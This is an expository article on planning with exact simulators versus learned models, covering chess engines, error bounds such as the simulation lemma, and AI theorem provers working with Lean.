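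In chess positions from Lichess puzzles, 99.9% of MAV's chosen moves were legal, and it updated the board correctly in almost every case. In randomly generated positions unlike any real game, both figures were 99.6%. If that error rate held throughout a search of 2,000 such positions, about eight would be wrong. The search discards any output it can't parse, but it can't detect a well-formed position that is incorrect. In Hex, another of the four games, MAV hadn't learned to track the board reliably, so Schultz and colleagues used a conventional game engine for the rules.

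| Chess player | Search per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| MAV | None | 2923 |
| MAV | 100 simulations | 2988 |
| MAV | 500 simulations | 3131 |
| MAV | 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, level 19 | 2 seconds | 3191 |
| Stockfish, level 20 | 2 seconds | 3474 |

More search made MAV stronger, and with 2,000 simulations it was level with Stockfish's second-highest setting. Stockfish's highest setting was 265 points ahead, which gives it an expected score of about 82%. Schultz and colleagues tied these ratings to a rating list for blitz chess, which overstates MAV's strength because, as they warn, MAV with search is too slow to play at blitz speed.

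They also trained a version of MAV to do the search itself, writing a small tree of moves and replies as text before choosing a move. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. In one example, MAV's first choice was a mistake, and it found the only winning move after examining three lines one step further. As with the transformer, the training data came from Stockfish, which had evaluated the positions in the example trees.

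### Language models and engines in 2025 and 2026

A language model trained on chess can now play at a high level without search. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for one such model, a version of Meta's Llama, based on its results against Stockfish at reduced strength. The same paper describes an earlier chess model, built on GPT-2, that lost every game through repeated illegal moves.

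General-purpose models were much weaker in 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is about 611. Part of the problem was following the rules. In *ChessArena* (2025), 8.7% of the moves by ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking were illegal when it had to work out the legal moves itself, compared with 0.3% when the prompt listed them. For a small Qwen model trained on chess, the list cut the rate from 30.7% to 0.2%. Listing the legal moves, which is one of the things an exact simulator can do, removed nearly all the illegal moves for both models.

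Some failures had little to do with chess. In one setting, 51.1% of o3's replies were in the wrong format, while only 1.6% contained illegal moves. Maia-1100, a chess network trained to imitate human players, ranked first and made no errors of either kind.

By October 2026 the general models had improved. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduces QUEEN, a language model trained on the results of searches over seven rounds. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one dip. The paper gives QUEEN an expected score of 97.4% against a frontier model labelled SOL and 94.6% against one labelled GEMINI, which puts the two frontier models near 2070 and 2200 on the Lichess scale. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are rough. QUEEN still ranked below Leela, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

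Traditional engines also examine far more positions. In their 1,000-game match, Stockfish searched 60 million a second and AlphaZero 60,000. MuZero ran 800 simulations in a tenth of a second, or about 8,000 a second, though in Go and on different hardware. Schultz and colleagues gave MAV at most 2,000 simulations per move, while a traditional engine may examine millions of positions. MAV gets more out of each position, but each one requires a call to a network with about 100 times as many parameters as AlphaZero's.

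### Strength, cost, reliability and range

Whether an exact simulator leads to stronger play depends on the kind of learned model it is compared with. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength, so exact rules gave no clear advantage when the rest of the program was similar. Language models still play worse than the best engines, but rule errors explain little of the gap for MAV, which almost always predicts the next position correctly. MAV gets stronger with every increase in search, and its main handicap is that it can't search enough in the time available.

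The exact simulator's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computing power, since code that moves a chess piece takes almost none. The saving over MuZero is modest, because AlphaZero also has to run a large network to evaluate each position. The saving over a language model is much greater, because the language model has to write out the new board and its legal moves as text. In all these experiments, using a learned model didn't avoid the work of coding the rules, because conventional game software produced or labelled the training data.

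An exact simulator is also more reliable than a learned model, especially in unfamiliar situations. MuZero's errors did little harm in board games as long as the search stayed close to moves the program would normally play. If a rule of chess changed, programmers could edit AlphaZero's rules engine and the search would immediately follow the new rule, though the network would need retraining to play well. MuZero would also have to learn the new rule from games played under it.

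Learned models have a wider range of uses. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same algorithm separately on each of three board games and 57 Atari games. It beat R2D2, the previous best program, in 42 of the Atari games, but R2D2 learned to play without planning, so the result doesn't show that a learned model beats planning in the game's own code. In He and colleagues' tests, which included Breakout, the exact code was the better model to plan with. A language model can also explain its moves in words, which a chess engine can't, so someone who wants a chess tutor might choose QUEEN over Leela even though QUEEN plays worse.

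Developers who want the strongest possible chess program have adopted learning to evaluate positions. Stockfish now does this with a small neural network designed for speed, and Leela's evaluation is also learned. Both still use the exact rules to look ahead, although MuZero's method has been public since 2019.

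## How accurate must a learned model be to replace an exact one?

MuZero matched AlphaZero in board games even though its model made mistakes, so a learned model doesn't have to be perfect. How accurate it has to be depends mostly on how far ahead the planner uses it to predict.

The simplest calculation assumes that a model's errors are independent. If it predicts each step correctly with probability p, it gets all n steps of a rollout right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step rollout is entirely correct about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% at 99.9% accuracy.

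Longer rollouts need much more accurate models. A robot that chooses ten actions a second takes 20,000 steps in about half an hour. To have a 90% chance of predicting every step correctly, a learned model needs an error rate per step of at most 1 − 0.9^(1/20,000), or about 5 in a million. An exact simulator's rollouts stay correct at any length.

In practice the errors are not independent, because each prediction becomes the input for the next one. Bista calls the result the compounding-error problem. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof of how fast the error can grow in a task without randomness. Suppose each prediction misses by at most ε, and the task itself stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. If the error after k steps is dₖ, then

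dₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L·dₖ

because the model adds a new miss while the task stretches the old one. After k steps, the error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

A learned model might add an error of at most ε = 0.01 at each step of a 50-step rollout, while each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. If L is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl behaves like this, since small differences in where it starts fade away. If L is 1, the error can reach 0.5, and if L is 1.1, it can reach 11.6. A pencil balanced on its tip is closer to the last case, since small differences in its starting angle grow as it falls.

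Better network design can slow the growth of prediction error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) normalises the signals inside the network, which limits how far the predicted state can move at each step. The predictions then drift at most in proportion to the rollout's length, though they can still be wrong.

### The simulation lemma

What matters for planning is how far these errors distort the predicted values, and the simulation lemma puts a limit on the distortion. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version for a program that learns an unfamiliar task by trying actions and counting what happens. They measured the error in each transition probability separately. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the more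 compact form that researchers now use. It needs these symbols:

- P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P̂ is the model's estimate of it.
- r(s, a) is the true reward, which lies between 0 and R, and r̂ is the model's estimate, in the same range.
- g is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps ahead counts gᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the highest possible value is R + gR + g²R + … = R/(1 − g). The number 1/(1 − g) is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter.
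- V(s) is the value of a fixed policy in the real task, and V̂(s) is its value in the model.
- e_r is the largest difference between r and r̂ for any state and action.
- e_p is the largest transition error for any state and action, measured as total variation: half the sum of |P − P̂| over all next states. It is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

The lemma is that, for every state,

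|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ e_r/(1 − g) + g·e_p·R/(1 − g)²

To derive it, start from the fact that a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. In the real task V = r + g·ΣPV, and in the model V̂ = r̂ + g·ΣP̂V̂, where the sums run over next states. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract g·ΣP̂V:

V − V̂ = (r − r̂) + g·Σ(P − P̂)V + g·ΣP̂(V − V̂)

The reward term is at most e_r. The middle term is at most g·e_p·R/(1 − g), because the model puts at most a share e_p of the probability on the wrong states, and no two states differ in value by more than R/(1 − g). Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The last term is then at most gD, so D ≤ e_r + g·e_p·R/(1 − g) + gD. Solving for D gives the lemma.

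Suppose the model's rewards are exact (e_r = 0) and run from 0 to 1, but at each step it assigns a thousandth of the probability to the wrong next states (e_p = 0.001). At g = 0.99, the value error is at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. At g = 0.999, the limit is 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Reward errors do much less damage. At the same g, with perfect transitions, a reward error of 0.001 per step shifts the value by at most 1 out of 1,000.

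Lobel and Parr showed that the standard lemma overestimates the damage from model errors on long horizons. The lemma adds more misplaced probability at every step, so over enough steps the total exceeds 1. They instead tracked how much probability the model and the real task still share after t steps. This is at least (1 − e_p)ᵗ, the same formula as in the calculation with independent errors. For e_r = 0, it limits the damage to R/(1 − g) − R/(1 − g(1 − e_p)).

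| Discount factor g | Highest possible value | Limit from the standard lemma | Limit from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this limit, so no general limit can be lower. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step and never breaks, but a model gives it a 0.001 chance of breaking for good at each step. At g = 0.999, the machine is worth 1,000 points, but in the model it is worth about 500.

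The lemma compares a policy's value in the model with the same policy's value in the real task. A planner that picks the best policy in the model can lose up to twice the lemma's error bound, because the model may undervalue the policy that is best in the real task and overvalue the one the planner picks. To keep the error in a fixed policy's value within 1% of the highest possible value, e_p has to be about 0.0001 at g = 0.99 and 0.00001 at g = 0.999.

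### Errors that do little harm

These limits describe the worst case, in which every error pushes the value in the same direction. Many errors don't change the value. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 10 points, or state B, worth 20. The next state is worth 15 on average. A model that always predicts state C, worth 15, is wrong every time, and its total-variation error is 1, the largest possible. Yet it gives the planner the right value. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, writes the lemma as an exact equation in which a transition error counts only if it changes the expected value of the next state.

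*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory that helps explain why MuZero can plan well with hidden states that don't reproduce the board. The theory starts with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the real task for those sets if, from every state and for every policy and function in them, it gives the same expected immediate reward plus discounted expected value of the function at the next state. A small network may be able to meet this standard even if it can't predict every detail of the next state. Grimm and colleagues also proved that training a model to predict states as accurately as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the same network could have represented.

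However, value equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and functions. If the goal changes and state C becomes worthless, the model that always predicts C will mislead the planner. As more policies and functions are included, fewer models qualify. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, four sufficiently different policies and ten sufficiently different functions rule out every set of transition probabilities except the true one. A model therefore has to be exact if it must serve every possible goal, though one built for a single goal can ignore a great deal.

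Replanning also limits the damage from prediction errors. A planner can take one step, observe the real state and plan again from there, which discards the error that has built up in its predictions. A 20,000-step task therefore doesn't need an accurate 20,000-step rollout. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the benefit on a simulated task where an agent must get through a door in a wall. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and allowing a second plan raised the total to 88%. Replanning helps less when a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass.

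*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a limit on how much a planner can lose, compared with the best possible policy, if it looks H steps ahead and relies on a value function after that. In the form that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives, it is

loss ≤ 2/(1 − gᴴ) · (C + e_s/2 + gᴴ·e_v)

C is the contribution of the model's errors, e_s is how far the search falls short of the best plan it could have found, and e_v is the largest error in the value function. Looking further ahead (a larger H) reduces the effect of e_v, because gᴴ shrinks, but lets the model's errors build up. With a learned model, the best H balances these two effects.

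### Errors that planners exploit

The simulation lemma can also give false confidence, because it requires e_p to cover every state and action, but developers usually measure a model's accuracy on data like its training data. A planner may consider actions that nobody took when collecting the training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the collected data and adds a term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

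Planning makes a model's errors more harmful because it selects the plans that look best, and a plan can look good because the model overrates it. Suppose one plan is worth 60 points and the model values it correctly. Its rivals are worth 50 points each, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. In this example, searching more plans leads to worse choices. With nine rivals, the planner picks the best plan about 81% of the time. With 999 rivals, it almost never does, because the model will almost certainly value at least one of them above 60 by chance.

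Tian and colleagues observed this effect in the wall task. Their planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 whose predicted outcomes were closest to the goal, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated the process 30 times. When they ran the current plan after each round, without replanning, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. In a separate test with 60 rounds, it fell to 28%. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and the predicted distance was almost no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes.

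Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data, which had recorded only half the distance the agent moved. The model therefore underestimated the effect of each action, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same mistake. Retraining on corrected data raised success to 82%.

They also found a repair that didn't change the model. A small network inferred from the predicted states what the actions in each part of the plan should add up to, and the planner penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success from 39% to 76%. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point in the search. The other six lost at most 8%, and the repair didn't significantly improve them. Exploitation is common but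 not universal. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that the known remedies reduce it without eliminating it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why it is hard to rule out. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real task. It proves that if a planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all the same. This remains true if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies. Some of these wrong rankings may be too small to matter, however, so the paper also works out when they must stay below a tolerance ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, the longest effective horizon that guarantees this is

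H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/e_p)]

With a tolerance of 1 point and e_p = 0.001, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. Extending it to about 100 steps requires an e_p of 0.0001, and extending it to 1,000 steps requires 0.000001. For long horizons, planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires reducing e_p to about a hundredth of its value.

Keeping the planner close to familiar behaviour, as MuZero's policy does, can limit how much it exploits the model's errors, but it also makes better strategies harder to find. An exact simulator avoids this tradeoff because its transitions are as reliable for unfamiliar plans as for familiar ones.

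### What an exact simulator leaves unsolved

An exact simulator sets e_p to zero, but the goal can still be wrong. A delivery planner that minimises distance may choose short routes that arrive late, even if its simulator predicts every arrival to the second. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies when transitions are perfect, where a planner can exploit a reward function that ranks policies differently from the intended one. More search makes the problem worse here too, because it finds plans that score higher on the wrong measure.

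The value function can be wrong as well. In the formula for looking H steps ahead, an exact simulator makes C zero but leaves e_s and e_v unchanged. Suppose g is 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, the search always finds the best plan, and the value function is off by at most half a point. A planner could then lose up to 99 points if it looks one step ahead, about 9.5 if it looks 10 steps ahead, and about 0.6 if it looks 100 steps ahead. An exact simulator lets a planner look that far without accumulating errors, but chess and Go have too many lines of play for a full search that deep, so their programs still depend on the value function.

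## Does exact proof checking keep specialised provers ahead?

Mathematicians can write a proof as computer code and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. Specialised provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof use a proof assistant much as AlphaZero uses its rules engine, trying out steps and searching through the results. General language models instead plan a proof in ordinary mathematical language, write it as code and correct the errors the proof assistant reports. Both approaches use the same exact checker, so comparing them can show whether searching inside it still gives specialised provers a lead.

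### A proof as a sequence of states

Most of this research uses a proof assistant called Lean. As Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a Lean proof is a series of tactics, or elementary proof steps. Lean's compiler runs them one at a time and tracks the goals that remain. For a planner, the state is the list of open goals, each with the facts available for proving it, and an action is a tactic. The proof is complete when no goals are left. A small core program, the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows from Lean's logical rules.

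*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) illustrates this with the logical rule that if p is true, and q or r is true, then p and q are both true or p and r are both true. In symbols, this is p ∧ (q ∨ r) → (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "implies".

| Tactic | Open goals afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Prove p ∧ (q ∨ r) → (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| Assume the left-hand side | From p ∧ (q ∨ r), prove (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
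| Separate the two assumptions | From p and q ∨ r, prove (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| Split q ∨ r into two cases | From p and q, prove (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r); from p and r, prove the same |
| Combine p and q | From p and r, prove (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) |
| Combine p and r | None |

Lean returns an error message if a tactic doesn't fit the current goal, but it can accept a tactic that leads to a dead end. Suppose a program has to prove (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) from p ∧ (q ∨ r). If it sets out to prove p ∧ q before splitting q ∨ r into cases, Lean accepts the step, but the program can't prove the new goal, because r might be true and q false. Lean computes the new goals exactly but doesn't estimate whether they are provable, so a prover that searches step by step needs a value function, as AlphaZero does.

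One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a tactic that creates several goals succeeds only if the program proves all of them. The Harmonic Team compares this search to a two-player game. The program picks the most promising tactic, then works on the hardest of the resulting goals, as if an opponent had chosen it. This avoids wasting time on the easier goals if the hardest one turns out to be impossible.

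Lean has far more possible moves than chess. A move in Lean, called a tactic, is a piece of text that can cite any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains more than 267,000 theorems. No program can list every possible tactic, so provers sample likely ones from a language model.

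### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's training method. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describe four main parts of its training:

1. Automatic formalisation. People have written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
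2. Imitation. The proof network learned from pairs of a state and the tactic that a human had used next, taken from libraries such as Mathlib.
3. Reinforcement learning. The program searched for a proof or disproof of each problem, and DeepMind used every proof that Lean verified to train the network further. Over several weeks it worked through millions of problems, moving on to harder ones as it improved.
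4. Training on the problem at hand. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of those until it could solve the original.

Translation errors do little harm in this kind of training, because the prover can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean will still check the result correctly.

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search that tackles the hardest goal first, with Lean in place of AlphaZero's rules engine.

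DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five students solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students work for nine hours over two sessions, while DeepMind's programs took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others.

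### The 2025 olympiad

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results with proofs in natural language. Their systems did not need anyone to translate the problems, and they planned their proofs without an exact simulator. Ju and colleagues also describe a method in which general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems by checking and revising their own proofs.

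Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the six problems, with machine-checked proofs. It uses a tree search like AlphaProof's, with a large language model as both the policy and the value function. The search merges states that differ only superficially, and it can abandon a false goal by proving its negation. Aristotle also retrains on its own attempts at a problem and solves geometry problems with a separate program outside Lean.

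Aristotle is built around tree search, but it already does much of its planning in ordinary language. To choose what to search for, it writes an informal proof, breaks that into lemmas (smaller results that build up to the main one) and translates each lemma into Lean. The tree search then tries to prove them. If the main theorem remains unproved, Aristotle revises the list, keeping the lemmas it has proved and replacing or subdividing others.

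### General models learn to use Lean

General models could explain a proof long before they could reliably write one in Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) measured the gap on 60 olympiad-style problems, half of them basic and half advanced. In earlier work, human experts had graded Gemini 2.5 Pro's natural-language proofs, which scored 55.2% on the basic problems and 17.6% on the advanced ones. When a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was asked to write complete Lean proofs in one go, 4.6% of its attempts succeeded on the basic problems and 0.2% on the advanced ones. Giving it a correct informal proof to translate hardly helped.

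Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the basic set with 128 independent attempts at each problem, and 36.6% with a single attempt and up to 20 rounds of correction using error messages. Between the same two setups, Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, fell from 10.0% to 6.6%. Kung and colleagues conclude that understanding errors and revising a long proof can matter as much as skill at writing Lean.

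The 2025 Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates, became a common test of systems that work this way. It has 12 problems, and the median human score was 2 points out of 120. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, and Kung and colleagues report these results:

| System | Approach | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised model, 128 one-shot attempts | 0 |
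| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model, 128 one-shot attempts | 0 |
| Aristotle | Tree search with informal reasoning | 9 or 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Model trained to prove theorems with Lean's tools | 11 |
| AxiomProver | Closed-source team of agents | 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General coding agent with Lean tools | 12 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a structured search | 12 |

Liu and colleagues credit Aristotle with ten problems, while Kung and colleagues found that it solved nine in two runs.

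Numina-Lean-Agent gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tools to look up the open goals at any point in a proof, try several tactics there and search Mathlib. In another tool, one copy of Gemini 3 Pro drafts an informal proof, and a second copy has to approve it three times. The agent solved 11 of the 12 problems with this informal prover and four without it. The exact checker was available in both cases, so the gain came from better planning outside Lean.

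The remaining problem, A5, asks for a proof that one kind of permutation is the most common. The agent kept getting stuck on the central lemma, so Liu and colleagues gave that lemma to a separate agent with a hint from GPT-5.2. The proof took 34 hours on a budget of about $1,000, compared with about $50 for most of the other problems.

Aristotle does better on speed and proof length. In Liu and colleagues' figures, Aristotle took 1,175 minutes in total on the ten problems both systems solved, and Numina-Lean-Agent took 1,541, but Aristotle runs many searches in parallel and Numina-Lean-Agent did not. Aristotle's proofs were also about a quarter as long (1,729 lines of code against 6,687). Liu and colleagues note that step-by-step search gives provers a built-in advantage at finding short proofs.

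### Planning with lemmas instead of tactics

LEAP uses a general model to plan proofs. It first writes an informal proof of the theorem and tries to translate it into Lean. If that fails, it proposes lemmas and writes a Lean proof that assumes them. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas. LEAP then treats each lemma as a new theorem and stores it so that other parts of the proof can use it.

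This is still a search, with alternative plans and backtracking, but each step is a whole lemma instead of a tactic. Some legal steps still make no progress. On problem A5, LEAP once proposed a lemma two steps down that was identical to the theorem it had started from. Lean accepted the plan, since any theorem follows from itself. LEAP normally has a language model review each plan and reject those that don't make the problem easier. Without the reviewer, it failed to solve A5 in eight attempts. The reviewer acts as a value function, using a general model's judgement in place of a network trained on searches.

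Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with other systems on their olympiad-style problems:

| System | Basic problems solved | Advanced problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP's lead over Aristotle was small on the basic problems and large on the advanced ones. Aristotle is proprietary, so Kung and colleagues could not match the two systems' models or computing power. The two rows with Gemini 3.1 Pro are a closer comparison, and the design around the model made a large difference between them. All the systems did poorly at geometry, which is hard to express in Lean without special tools.

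### AlphaProof as one tool among several

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus provides a more direct test, because Tsoukalas and colleagues ran general models with and without AlphaProof. They used four agents, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- The basic agent edits a Lean file, reads the errors and tries again. At the end of each round it leaves notes for the next.
- A second agent can also ask AlphaProof to prove individual goals.
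- A third keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, ranks them with a cheaper model and develops the most promising.
- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the shared collection.

The full agent attempted 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

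One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, shows how the general model and AlphaProof can divide the work. Take one set of all the numbers whose base-3 digits are only 0s and 1s, and another of all those whose base-4 digits are only 0s and 1s. The problem is to determine how sparse the sums of one number from each set can be among the whole numbers. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, Gemini split the proof into four goals, and AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. Gemini classed the fourth as too big and broke it up, starting with the idea of finding powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal. AlphaProof then proved the remaining goals in under three minutes.

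AlphaProof contributed much less on most of the other problems. When the researchers reran the nine with the simpler agents, the basic agent solved them all. Of the six problems with detailed published costs, adding AlphaProof to the basic agent saved money on two and made no clear difference to cost on the other four. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than either of these agents on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the rest. AlphaProof's own tree search, without Gemini, solved none of the nine. The basic agent also solved none when it ran on smaller Gemini models, so the general model's strength mattered more than any other component.

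These nine problems can't show which agent is best overall, because the researchers chose them from those the full agent had solved. The basic agent might have solved others that the full agent missed. The basic agent's performance surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. When they planned the work, simple loops performed poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full agent. They now expect its remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

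### How much does the general approach cost?

A specialised prover could still be the better choice if it did the same work for less money. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *h1* with a simple program that puts any language model in a loop with Lean. The model edits a file, and Lean returns the errors and open goals after every edit. Once the model submits the proof or reaches a limit on turns, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the check fails, a language model summarises the progress so far and the loop continues until the money runs out.

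AlphaProof has a published score of 50 on a set of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched that score in h1 with a spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 78. Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, solved 34 of 100 algebra problems at doctoral level or beyond, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad in Lean for about $8 each. It was released before the contest, so it could not have learned the answers in training, but Moalla and colleagues can't rule that out for the older problems.

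Much of the paper compares h1 with elaborate systems that also use general models. GPT-5.2, running alone in h1, solved all 12 Putnam problems. A5 cost $81.52, whereas Numina-Lean-Agent had needed a separate agent and a far larger budget for that problem. On five Erdős problems, a single long attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent, using the same model, succeeded 76% of the time at $317 per success.

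Problem 125 was an exception. The full Nexus agent solved it, while all 16 of h1's attempts ended because Lean ran out of time. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of AlphaProof alone at about $60 per problem in their experiments, so using it can be worthwhile when a few hard goals hold up a proof. AlphaProof is older than the models that now outperform it, and a tree search built on a 2026 model might do considerably better.

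Exact checking has kept its value better than the tree search that specialised provers built around Lean, which no longer gives a consistent advantage. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, a loop that makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and budget, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. When they removed h1's tools for searching the library, testing fragments of a proof and inspecting goals, its score fell to 49. General models therefore benefit from Lean throughout the work, and use it partly as a simulator, by trying a step and looking at the goals that remain.

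Researchers are designing new experiments accordingly. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures from the same encyclopedia of integer sequences. It uses a plain loop with Lean and a few mathematical software packages, and limits spending to $50 per conjecture on its full set.

### Research mathematics with and without Lean

General models have also advanced quickly on problems that don't involve Lean. FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems, checks final answers, not proofs. On its hardest tier, Ju and colleagues cite scores of 15% for GPT-5 and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

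Unlike a correct answer to a FrontierMath problem, a new theorem needs further checking, because a convincing informal proof can be wrong. Ju and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro a question about algebraic groups that they believed was unpublished, and its proof was completely incorrect. Their own system, which drafts and checks proofs in natural language with the help of a theorem search engine, answered the question correctly. It also settled an open problem in algebra from 2014, and a second agent then translated the proof into Lean and filled gaps in the informal version.

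Expert mathematicians can also check proofs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that a group including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified. But experts have limited time, and the number of proofs is growing. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

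Informal proofs now often come before Lean proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that translated seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems into Lean. A natural-language agent built on Gemini had solved the main case of one of those problems by itself. Aristotle, the specialised system used for comparison, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Lean proofs remain easiest in fields that Mathlib covers well. AlphaProof Nexus had most of its successes in combinatorics, optimisation and number theory, and it left 344 of the 353 Erdős problems unsolved. Large projects also need many agents working together, but h1 supports only one agent working on one file. Moalla and colleagues note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours, for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

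### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone has to check that the statement is the one they meant. Small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics make this harder. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean, so the claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false there, because it fails when n is 0.

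Translation mistakes matter more as provers get stronger. A faulty version of a famous conjecture may be far easier to settle than the real one, so a wide search is likely to find the easy proof or disproof. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 problems listed as open, it settled eight, but it also produced short disproofs of mistranslated statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing condition.

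Sometimes the flaw is in the original wording. Erdős problem 125 asks about the "density" of a set, meaning the share of whole numbers that belong to it. That share may keep fluctuating as the numbers grow, so mathematicians distinguish lower density from upper density. The Nexus agent first found a proof that relied on a reading other than lower density. Mathematicians then amended the problem to specify lower density, and the agent solved that version too. In another case, the agent proved a result about real-valued functions, but Ben Green, who had posed the problem, then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones.

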